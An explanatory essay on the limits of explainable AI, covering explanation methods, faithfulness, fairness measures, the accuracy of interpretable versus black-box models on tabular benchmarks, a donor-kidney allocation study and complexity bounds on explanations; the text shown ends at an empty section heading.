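# The limits of explainable AI: accuracy, understanding, fairness and the case for testing behaviour

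## What it means to explain a learned model

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to tell people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Such models score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments, read medical scans and estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Many are so complex that even their developers cannot tell from reading them why one person scored high and another low. Some researchers build methods that generate explanations. Others would instead use simpler models or rely on behavioural tests, which check a model using only its inputs and outputs.

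The need to explain AI systems is older than the term "explainable AI". *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) traces it to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. People had written MYCIN's rules by hand, so the program could answer a doctor's "why?" by citing the rules behind a diagnosis. By the 1990s researchers were attempting something similar for neural networks, which was harder because nobody had written the networks' rules.

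### Where the rules come from

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan can train a model on its records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, debts and years at the current address, and a label recording whether the person repaid. The developers pick a general form for the model, with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to bring the model's outputs as close as it can to the labels. In least squares, the textbook case, this means minimising the sum of the squared gaps between outputs and labels. The finished model turns a new applicant's features into a score, and the bank approves everyone above some cut-off.

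This procedure is called supervised learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, presents it as a way to deal with a shortage of data. With unlimited records, the bank could look up how often people with exactly this applicant's features had repaid. But the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, most of which will never appear in any bank's files. So the algorithm has to generalise to them from the combinations that are in the records.

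The developers of a loan model choose the records, the features, the form of the model and the measure of error, and training produces the rule that fits best. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse people who moved last year". The learned rule may be sensible, or it may exploit some accident of the records that no loan officer would accept as a reason, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two.

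### A loan model small enough to read

Suppose the bank's trained model follows a simple rule and approves an applicant only if income is high *and* residence at the current address is long. Applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B, and group membership is not an input to the model. Half of each group has a high income, and within each group income is independent of length of residence. Residence is long for 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

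| Income | Residence | Model's decision | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | Approve | 40% | 20% |
| High | Short | Reject | 10% | 30% |
| Low | Long | Reject | 40% | 20% |
| Low | Short | Reject | 10% | 30% |

The model therefore approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

Both features are realistic. US lenders have to give reasons when they turn someone down, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample rejection notices, includes both insufficient income and length of residence on its checklist of reasons. Real credit models use far more than two features, but the toy version is useful because its true rule is visible, so anyone can compare an explanation with the rule and see what the explanation got right.

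### Interpretable models and black boxes

The loan rule is an interpretable model, meaning one small or structured enough that a person can follow its actual computation. A short decision tree is also interpretable, since a reader can trace an applicant's path through its if-then branches. So is a generalized additive model (GAM), which fits one curve per feature and adds up the curves' heights at the applicant's values, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself.

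A black-box model is one in which people cannot follow how the input leads to the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons for this: a model may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors, and its maker does not publish the formula. The two problems need different remedies. A court order or a change in the law could force a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure would not make a deep neural network understandable, because even its owner can print out every parameter and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

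Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are among the most complicated learned models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. These models also choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, a difficulty that does not arise with a credit score.

There is no sharp border between the two classes. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and cannot have an all-purpose definition. Even the simplest kind of model becomes unreadable if it is large enough. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) observes that nobody can take in a linear model with thousands of significant features, even though every weight is visible.

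The vocabulary is also inconsistent. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) reports that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, but add that NIST, the US standards institute, defines the two terms the other way round.

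### Explanations after the fact

A black-box model needs a separate method to explain its output. An explanation produced this way, after training, is called post hoc. The bank then has two pieces of software to worry about, the model and the explainer, and most of the problems with explainable AI arise because the two can disagree.

Post hoc explanations can be local, covering one output such as an applicant's rejection, or global, covering the model's behaviour on all inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect customers to care mostly about local explanations, and developers, validators and regulators about global ones. The two can be quite different for the same model. A global explanation of the loan rule has to mention income and residence, while a local explanation of why a high earner with a short residence was rejected need only mention residence.

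In either case, the explanation is about the model, not the world. Martens and colleagues stress that "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "why am I not creditworthy?" are different questions, and an explanation method answers only the first. Long residence might predict repayment only because it goes along with something else, such as a steady job. The explanation will still cite residence, and this is correct because the model used it.

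Three kinds of explanation dominate the discussion of models that score people. One of them, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its share in one output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache get positive weights and the absence of fatigue counts against the diagnosis. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one person, and divides it among the features. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from insurance supervisors, an insurer could use SHAP to tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on a premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%. People like this tidy format, but there is more than one defensible way to divide the difference.

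A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. To make one, an analyst runs many inputs through the black box and trains a small tree or a short linear formula on the outputs instead of on real repayments. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a local surrogate around a single input. It makes many altered copies of that input, runs the black box on each, gives more weight to the copies closer to the original, and fits a linear model with only a few features. Even if the black box's boundary between approval and rejection is very curved, a straight line can describe a short stretch of it. LIME is fast for modest models. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. The surrogate's weights also serve as feature attributions, so the two categories overlap.

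A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a lender that rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest sufficient change, though Wachter and colleagues accept that several alternatives may help a person more than the single nearest one, since some changes are out of reach. The method requires only the ability to try inputs, not access to the model's internals. In the loan example, a rejected applicant with a high income would be told: "If you had lived at your current address for long enough, the model would have approved you." That explanation is true, short and easy to act on, although the change takes time.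 An applicant who falls short on both income and time at their address needs a longer explanation, because neither change is enough alone.

### Faithfulness

All of these can be unfaithful to the model, a problem that an interpretable model cannot have. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Martens and colleagues give a clear example of an unfaithful explanation, in which a credit explanation cites employment stability even though the model does not use it.

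Subtler failures depend on what "matches" means. It can mean that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, but the percentage of agreement doesn't show where they disagree. Suppose somebody explains the loan model with the surrogate "approve if income is high". The surrogate agrees with the model on 80% of applicants, but it is wrong about every high earner with short residence, and these applicants make up the other 20%.

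On the stricter reading, an explanation must match the model's computation, so even perfect agreement on outputs is not enough. Rudin's example is COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that the real formula is probably not linear and may use age and criminal history without using race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, ProPublica's model could use race to imitate the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use it. This leaves open whether the scores are fair, but it means that a good imitation is not enough to establish which features a model uses.

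### What people want explanations for

Explanations have had their clearest successes in finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME then showed that its predictions depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy score could not have revealed this fault, because the held-out posts had the same pattern. Once LIME had identified the words, the fault was easy to recognise because they were obviously irrelevant. With a feature such as length of residence, it is harder to tell whether the model has found a real pattern or an accidental one.

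Trust is a less clearly defined aim. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Martens and colleagues list acceptance and adoption of the system as the first purpose of explanation and the exposure of faulty reasoning as the third. These purposes can conflict. An explanation that satisfies a vendor who wants customers to accept a model may be of no use to an auditor who wants to catch its mistakes.

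Wachter and colleagues name three purposes an explanation can serve for the people affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. The last is recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision from a model presumed right. Contestation means arguing that the decision was wrong and should be reversed. Our high earner could seek recourse by staying at the same address for a few years, or contest the decision by showing that the bank has the wrong moving date on file or arguing that a lender shouldn't consider how many addresses an applicant has had.

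Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. The US rules on rejection notices are more concrete and include a kind of faithfulness requirement. According to the CFPB, a lender must state the factors it actually used and may not simply tick the closest item on the form. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without mentioning that the residence was too short, so a notice that follows the rule can give less information than a one-sentence counterfactual.

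Fairness is the aim that has drawn the most public attention. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, writes in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that the risk of reinforcing social biases has prompted calls for ways to understand and audit how these systems reach their decisions. Leaving race or sex out of the data does not remove this risk, because permitted inputs known as proxy features carry information about a protected trait. In the loan example, length of residence is a proxy feature because long residence is twice as common in group A.

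Checking whether a model treats groups of people alike requires a group fairness measure, which compares outcomes or error rates between the groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures, and two matter most here.

*Equal approval rates* requires the model to approve the same share of each group. The loan model fails because it approves 40% of one group and 20% of the other. *Classification* raises a standard objection that a careless or hostile decision-maker can satisfy this measure. A company might hire the same share of each group, choosing carefully from one and almost at random from the other, and then point to the second group's poor results.

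*Equal error rates* requires the model to wrongly reject the same share of each group among applicants who would have repaid, and to wrongly approve the same share of each group among those who would have defaulted. The objection is that when groups differ in how often they repay, even the most accurate possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so making them equal worsens predictions for somebody. The measure also inherits any injustice in the labels. Unlike the other measure, it requires knowing who would have repaid. The loan example doesn't include that information, so the rule's error rates are unknown, and reading the rule more closely will not reveal them.

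## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Researchers have argued for 25 years about whether interpretable models predict as well as black boxes. If they did, there would be little reason to use a black box for decisions about people, or to build a separate explainer for one.

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, argued in a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. Breiman gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which Breiman invented, trains many trees on random variations of the data and combines their votes. It got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is roughly the approach of post hoc explanation.

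Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says simple classifiers often do about as well as complex ones on data whose features already mean something, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. Her best-known example is a three-rule rival to COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, with its 130-odd factors.

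Rudin also argues that in practice, an analyst who can read a model can notice faults in the data, fix them and train again, so the readable model may end up more accurate. Benchmarks miss this benefit because they train every algorithm on the same fixed dataset. The argument is plausible, but explanations of black-box models can also reveal faults in the data, as LIME did for the newsgroup classifier.

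### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's explanation of why simple models can match the accuracy of complex ones draws on the same essay by Breiman. Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a linear formula, and several of these formulas may be nearly tied for best even though they use different variables. Breiman took this as a warning against believing any one formula. Rudin uses it to argue that if the data allow many accurate models, at least one is likely to be simple.

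A dataset's Rashomon set consists of all the models that predict it about equally well. An analyst chooses a tolerance, such as one percentage point of accuracy, and includes every model within that distance of the best one.

When outcomes are noisy, two models can disagree about many people and still be almost equally accurate. Two borrowers with identical records can turn out differently because one of them loses a job, which no model can predict from the application form. Suppose a tenth of all applicants have a 55% chance of repaying. A model that predicts repayment for all of them is right 55% of the time, and a model that predicts default is right 45% of the time. If the two models agree about everyone else, their overall accuracy differs by only one percentage point. If these applicants were certain to repay, the difference would be ten points. In general, predicting the less likely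 outcome for a group instead of the more likely one lowers overall accuracy by the group's share of the applicants multiplied by |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the group's chance of repaying, so the loss is zero when *p* is 50%.

Limited data makes the difference even harder to detect. In a test on 1,000 applicants, the two models would disagree on 100 of them, and about 55 of those would repay. The worse model would match or beat the better one by chance in nearly one in five such tests.

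Noise therefore produces many models with nearly the same accuracy. If the borderline tenth is divided into twenty equal groups, a model can predict either outcome for each group, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million models, all within one point of the best. (They also give the same borderline applicant conflicting predictions, which matters to anyone contesting a decision.) The most accurate of these models may have an irregular boundary that runs between the groups. A simple rule with one straight cut will get some of the groups wrong, but if its mistakes fall on borderline people, it loses very little accuracy and also belongs to the Rashomon set.

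Even a set of a million models may not contain a simple one. The argument works when some simple model captures the strong patterns and misses only weak ones, which is likely when the features are few and meaningful and much of the outcome is luck. Someone also has to find that model, and searching for the best possible small tree is a much harder computation than growing a large forest.

Photographs do not meet these conditions. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, since a dog can appear anywhere in the frame. A model with one readable curve per pixel would therefore be easy to inspect but useless. Photographs also have little noise to limit the advantage of more complex models. People mostly agree on whether a picture contains a dog, so a better model can keep improving until it is nearly perfect. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with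 stored examples, which makes their last step readable, but a deep network still determines what counts as similar.

Simple models predict language far worse than large ones do, even though language is so noisy that nobody can reliably predict the next word of a sentence. They do worse because what a word contributes depends on its order and on text that may be pages away. Noise is not enough to make simple models competitive if none of them captures the strong patterns. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article on research at the business school, accepts that a black box may be the only feasible choice for face detection, image-based diagnosis and systems like ChatGPT, so the serious dispute is about tabular data.

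### How a GAM and an EBM compute a prediction

The strongest interpretable competitors on tables are modern GAMs, the models that add up one curve per feature. The sum starts from a baseline number. For a yes-or-no outcome the total is in log-odds, and a fixed formula turns it into a probability:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Say a lender's GAM has a baseline *b* of 1.0. An applicant's income contributes −0.4, one year at the current address contributes −0.7, and low debts contribute +0.3. The sum is 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% chance of repaying. If the residence curve is at +0.2 for five years, the same applicant would, after that long at the address, have a sum of 1.1 and a 75% chance of repaying.

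A model that adds up curves can still represent the toy loan rule, which requires both high income and long residence, by giving one point for each and approving at two. A plain sum cannot handle a feature whose effect reverses depending on another feature, for example if long residence went with repayment among high earners and with default among low earners. The model then needs a pairwise term, a small grid of heights for combinations of the two features.

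An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves by boosting, a technique that builds a model out of many small corrections. The algorithm fits a tiny tree to the model's remaining errors using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then does the same with the next feature and cycles through them all, often thousands of times. Since each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for income add up to a single step-shaped income curve, and the trees are no longer needed. Afterwards, the algorithm looks for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining error and fits a limited number of grids for them.

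Like EBMs, the popular black-box methods CatBoost and XGBoost use boosting. The main difference is that they let one tree split on several features, so their trees can't be combined into one curve per feature. Comparing an EBM with CatBoost therefore comes close to measuring how much accuracy a model loses by being readable.

Whether an EBM is readable depends on the standard and the reader. An EBM with thirty features has thirty curves and perhaps a dozen grids. INSEAD's researchers use a much stricter standard, which holds that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes. A patient validator can work through thirty curves, but customers or caseworkers may not understand them.

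### The evidence for a free lunch

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, the most direct test of GAMs, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned all the models thoroughly, for a total of 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This means that interpretable models don't always predict less accurately, but they could still do so on some datasets, or by a small amount on average.

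The study that INSEAD Knowledge describes covered nearly 100 classification datasets, on subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. That is impressive, because the researchers counted only small models as explainable. On the other 30% or so, the explainable model was less accurate, and a count of datasets does not show by how much. This does not undermine the article's practical advice, which is to build the simple model first, measure how much the black box adds, and keep the simple one if the difference is insignificant.

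Choosing which simple model to use is itself a problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It compared nine methods on 137 regression problems, where the model predicts a quantity, and seven on 79 classification problems, where it predicts a category, counting EBMs once in each group. The regression methods had a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, at the top. The classification methods had no stable order, and a dataset's measurable characteristics, such as its size or linearity, gave little help in predicting which method would perform best. Someone who tries one small tree, finds it inaccurate and gives up on interpretable models may have picked the wrong one for that dataset.

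Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results cannot show how much less accurate any of them is than a black box. They did find that methods that explicitly search for a sparse structure take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". EBMs seem to avoid most of this slowdown. In *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), an EBM with default settings took a median of about five seconds per 1,000 records to train, compared with about seven for CatBoost.

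### Newer rivals

Black boxes have improved a good deal since Kruschel's comparison. TabArena is a public leaderboard that its maintainers update as new models arrive. To build it, Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They test most kinds of model with default settings and with settings tuned by trying 200 random configurations. They also test an ensemble, a weighted average of several tuned versions, which usually does best.

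A new type of model, the tabular foundation model, now dominates the leaderboard. It is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. A bank would give it the records of past borrowers and a new applicant's details, and it would return a prediction without further training. This makes the network opaque in an additional way, because its parameters are the same whether the table is about loans or wine and so contain no loan rule that anyone could print out, even in principle.

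*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on one such model, includes the full 99-entry leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. The leaderboard's main score is Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A method rated *d* points above another should win on a share of datasets given by 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 400-point lead predicts a win on about 91% of them. The scale is set so that an untuned random forest scores 1,000. The win rates below are calculated from this formula, and all the methods except Kumo-Tabular are the tuned and ensembled versions.

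| Method | Elo | Expected share of datasets on which it beats the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Random forests, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction in 2001, now rank below an interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). That comparison supports Rudin's side, but black boxes have also improved since 2001. The EBM should lose to CatBoost on seven datasets out of ten, and to the leading model on almost all of them. The claim that interpretable models generally match the best black boxes on tabular data is therefore out of date.

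The EBM's rating also slightly overstates how well an interpretable model performs, because it is for an average of several EBMs, which is harder to read than a single one. A single tuned EBM has an Elo of 1220.

The overall ranking combines classification and regression tasks, where the gaps differ widely. On the 38 classification datasets, CatBoost leads the EBM by 98 points, so it should win about 64% of the time. On the 13 regression datasets, it leads by 371 points and should win about 89% of the time. Most decisions about people that raise demands for explanation, such as whether to lend, hire or release, are classification tasks.

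Another reason for caution is that TabArena uses only datasets whose records can sensibly be split at random into training and test sets, whereas a lender trains on past borrowers and has to predict future ones. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets that includes splits by time and by group, although it has no EBM. Kumo-Tabular should beat CatBoost about 80% of the time on BeyondArena's classification datasets, compared with 95% on TabArena's. The datasets and competitors also differ, so the harder splits may not explain the whole drop, but a lender should probably not count on the full lead.

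### From win rates to the size of the loss

Elo ratings are based on which model wins each comparison, so they don't measure how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. If CatBoost beat the EBM by a tiny margin on every dataset, its rating would be far higher, even though the difference in accuracy would be too small to matter to a bank.

The "improvability" column is meant to measure how far each method falls short of the best one. For each dataset, Erickson and colleagues subtract the best method's error from the given method's error, then divide by the given method's error. The column gives the average across datasets. The error of the best method on each dataset was on average 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 16.7% lower than CatBoost's, so by this measure CatBoost shares most of the EBM's shortfall.

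Stating the gap between two models as a percentage of error can mislead, because a small gap looks large when there is little error left. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On a dataset about airline customers' satisfaction, CatBoost has an AUC of 0.995 and the EBM 0.986. On German credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the figures are 0.795 and 0.787. The gaps are nearly the same, at 0.009 and 0.008, but they equal about 64% of the EBM's error on the airline data and about 4% on the loan data.

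It is better to look at individual datasets, using figures from Erickson and colleagues. Their comparison predates the 2026 foundation models but includes three earlier ones. Results for the regression datasets are given as root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical size of a prediction error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | Linear | EBM | CatBoost | Best single model |
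|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| Home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Polish company bankruptcy | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Use of coupons by drivers | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Airline satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
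| Health-insurance expenses | RMSE | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,519 | 4,499 |
| Diamond prices | RMSE | 1,144 | 612 | 521 | 510 |
| Airfoil noise | RMSE | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

On the three consumer-credit datasets, the EBM gives up almost no accuracy. Its largest gap to CatBoost is on German credit. Out of 1,000 pairs of a good and a bad borrower, CatBoost would rank 795 correctly and the EBM 787, a difference smaller than the variation between splits of the data. On home-equity credit the EBM is slightly ahead, and on health-insurance expenses no other single model beats it.

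On airfoil noise, by contrast, the EBM's typical error is 45% larger than CatBoost's. The data come from wind-tunnel measurements, and the outcome follows from physical conditions with little luck involved. The Rashomon argument would lead us to expect this gap, since it implies that readable models are about as accurate as complex ones when the outcome is noisy, but less accurate when there is a lot of fine structure to learn.

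The pattern has exceptions. Whether a driver uses a coupon is quite noisy, since even the best model has an AUC of only 0.852, yet the EBM still trails it by 0.045. Perhaps coupon use depends on particular combinations of coupon, time of day and passengers, which one curve per feature would miss. On Polish bankruptcies the EBM beats CatBoost, but a 2025 foundation model cuts the remaining error almost in half, which would matter to a lender to companies.

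The newest foundation models could widen the accuracy gap in consumer credit too. On classification datasets in the October 2026 table, the best method's error is on average 22% lower than the EBM's. A gain of that size on German credit would raise the AUC from 0.787 to about 0.834, which would be worth significant money to a lender. So large a gain seems unlikely there, because boosted trees, neural networks and foundation models all scored just below 0.80 on that dataset in the 2025 results, as they would if noise in the data limited their accuracy. But an average over datasets can't show how much a particular bank would gain, which the bank can find out by testing both kinds of model on its own records.

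### Who pays for a small loss: donated kidneys

Even a gap of one percentage point can matter when it affects people. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of that size in a setting where people are waiting for a kidney transplant.

Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. The organisation handling a kidney must offer it to compatible patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while offers fail. The organisation can instead place it out of sequence, which may save it but skips higher-priority patients. It therefore helps to know early which kidneys will be hard to place. Pollack and colleagues trained models on about 100,000 kidneys to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and tested them on another 21,574.

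The black box was XGBoost. The interpretable system, the Arbitrator, combines a single decision tree with 80 if-then rules extracted from a random forest. Each part estimates the chance of early acceptance with a 99% confidence interval. It recommends leaving the kidney in sequence if the interval lies entirely above two thirds, recommends moving it if the interval lies entirely below, and otherwise abstains. The threshold reflects a value judgement that leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue is twice as bad as needlessly skipping people. The Arbitrator follows the recommendation unless both parts abstain or contradict each other. It settled 93.5% of cases this way and passed the remaining 6.5% to XGBoost, which stood in for a human reviewer.

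XGBoost classified 81.5% of the kidneys correctly and the Arbitrator 80.2%. The paper puts the gap at 1.4 percentage points, calculated before rounding. The single tree alone would have been 2.7 points less accurate than XGBoost, still much better than the standard index of donor-kidney quality, which was 7.6 points less accurate. The Arbitrator relied on XGBoost for the deferred cases, so its score is not that of a purely interpretable system.

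On the test set, the Arbitrator made nearly 300 more mistakes than XGBoost. Based on the published error rates, it wrongly left about 215 more hard-to-place kidneys in the queue and needlessly moved about 70 more out of it. Most of the extra mistakes were of the first kind, which the researchers weighted more heavily, so the average penalty per decision was 9.1% higher. Of 2,738 relatively good kidneys that had gone unused, XGBoost flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the Arbitrator flagged 1,920.

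Those 159 kidneys are the clearest measure of what the readable model gave up. A flag does not guarantee a transplant, so they should not be counted as 159 lost operations. Any loss falls on patients who might have received one of these organs, and on those higher on the list whom the system skips for no good reason. Neither group chose the model, and a patient who misses out this way will never find out. The clinicians and auditors who have to vouch for the system gain most directly from readable rules. Lending differs because a bank that uses a slightly worse model bears part of the loss itself through defaults, while some applicants who would have repaid are rejected.

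About two thirds of the loss came from the 14% of kidneys on which only one of the two interpretable parts was confident. On the 79% where both parts agreed with confidence, the Arbitrator was nearly as accurate as XGBoost, at 84.9% against 85.3%. A designer could remove much of the loss by sending the 14% to a doctor as well, if the doctor does at least as well as XGBoost, but this would mean many more cases to review.

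Readable rules may benefit patients despite the loss of accuracy, because accuracy here means agreement with what happened in the past, and past refusals were not always wise. In an exploratory exercise without a full clinical review, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the Arbitrator's confident recommendations with the medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. One of those eight rules moves certain kidneys out of sequence when the donor's creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, is very high, even if the quality index is good. Recent studies suggest that such injury need not shorten the life of the transplant, so the rule may preserve surgeons' outdated reluctance to use these kidneys. XGBoost could have learned the same reluctance from the same records, but nobody could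 have found it by reading its trees.

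## Why a short explanation cannot fully match a complex model

An organisation that chooses a black box because it predicts better has to rely on post hoc explanations. Better methods may fix some of the faults in these explanations, but a short text will still leave out part of a complicated rule.

### More rules than explanations

Suppose a lender's model uses twenty yes-or-no features, which allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers. A decision rule has to approve or reject each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. If explanations are limited to 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, there are fewer than 2^1,001 of them, and each can describe at most one rule exactly. Almost every rule therefore has no exact explanation that short.

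Allowing an explanation to make some mistakes hardly helps if the rule has no pattern. For all but a tiny fraction of these rules, even the best 1,000-bit explanation agrees with the rule on at most 52% of the combinations, and tossing a coin would get about 50%. The only exact account of such a rule is a list of its decisions, which would be as long as a novella.

Banks do not use rules like that. The toy loan rule, which approves people with a high income and a long residence, fits on one line however many other features the application form has. Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how complicated a particular rule is. It is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the rule's output for every input. A million approvals in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have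 a complexity of about a million bits. Switching to another programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, but the length of any program that gives the right outputs is an upper limit on it.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second model that takes the same inputs as the first and is meant to give the same outputs, much like a surrogate. The paper's complexity gap theorem states that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must disagree with it on at least one input. If such an explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, so the model would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is a contradiction.

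The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it guarantees only that a simpler explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input. An explanation of the lender's model could be right about 1,048,575 combinations and wrong about one that no applicant will ever have. The theorem also concerns the complexity of the rule, not the size of the file that stores the model. A neural network with a million parameters might have learned exactly the toy loan rule, in which case the one-line explanation would match it on every input.

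Rao makes the stronger claim that any explanation of a random rule must get at least a quarter of the decisions wrong, even if the explanation is nearly as long as the full list of decisions. That can't be right, because someone could list the correct decisions for 60% of the combinations, guess the rest, and get about 80% right. Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list, which is 189,000 bits for the lender. Even an explanation that long would get at least a quarter of a truly random rule's decisions wrong.

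### More features and smaller neighbourhoods

Rao also examines how the length of an explanation grows with the number of features. Here the model gives a score, and moving an input by some distance changes the score by at most *L* times that distance. One way to explain such a model is to cut each feature's range into intervals and list one score for each cell of the resulting grid. With ten intervals per feature, three features give 1,000 cells and twenty give 10²⁰. For *d* features and a tolerated error of δ, the list takes on the order of (*L*/δ)^*d* × log(*L*/δ) bits.

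This formula gives a length that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Some models do need an explanation that grows exponentially. For example, the counting argument applies again if a model's score has a small random bump or dip in every cell. But Rao states a lower limit for *every* gradually changing model, and a model that gives everyone the same score is a counterexample. GAMs are a more useful counterexample. If a GAM has twenty curves with ten steps each, 200 heights and a baseline explain it exactly. The length of the explanation can therefore depend far more on how features interact than on how many there are.

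Real data can also vary in fewer ways than it has features. Rao shows that if records with 1,000 features lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the formula is 10 instead of 1,000, as long as errors are counted only on inputs that occur in practice.

A local explanation never has to be longer than a global one, because the global one also covers the neighbourhood. Rao makes the much stronger claim that the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. The proof holds only where the neighbourhood is so small that the score stays within the tolerance throughout. If the score can change by at most two points per £1,000 of income and the tolerance is one point, the neighbourhood extends £500 either way, and "the score is about 61" is a faithful explanation that gives no reason for the score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into smaller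 regions but does not count the bits needed to store a score for each one.

### Performance has a price in length

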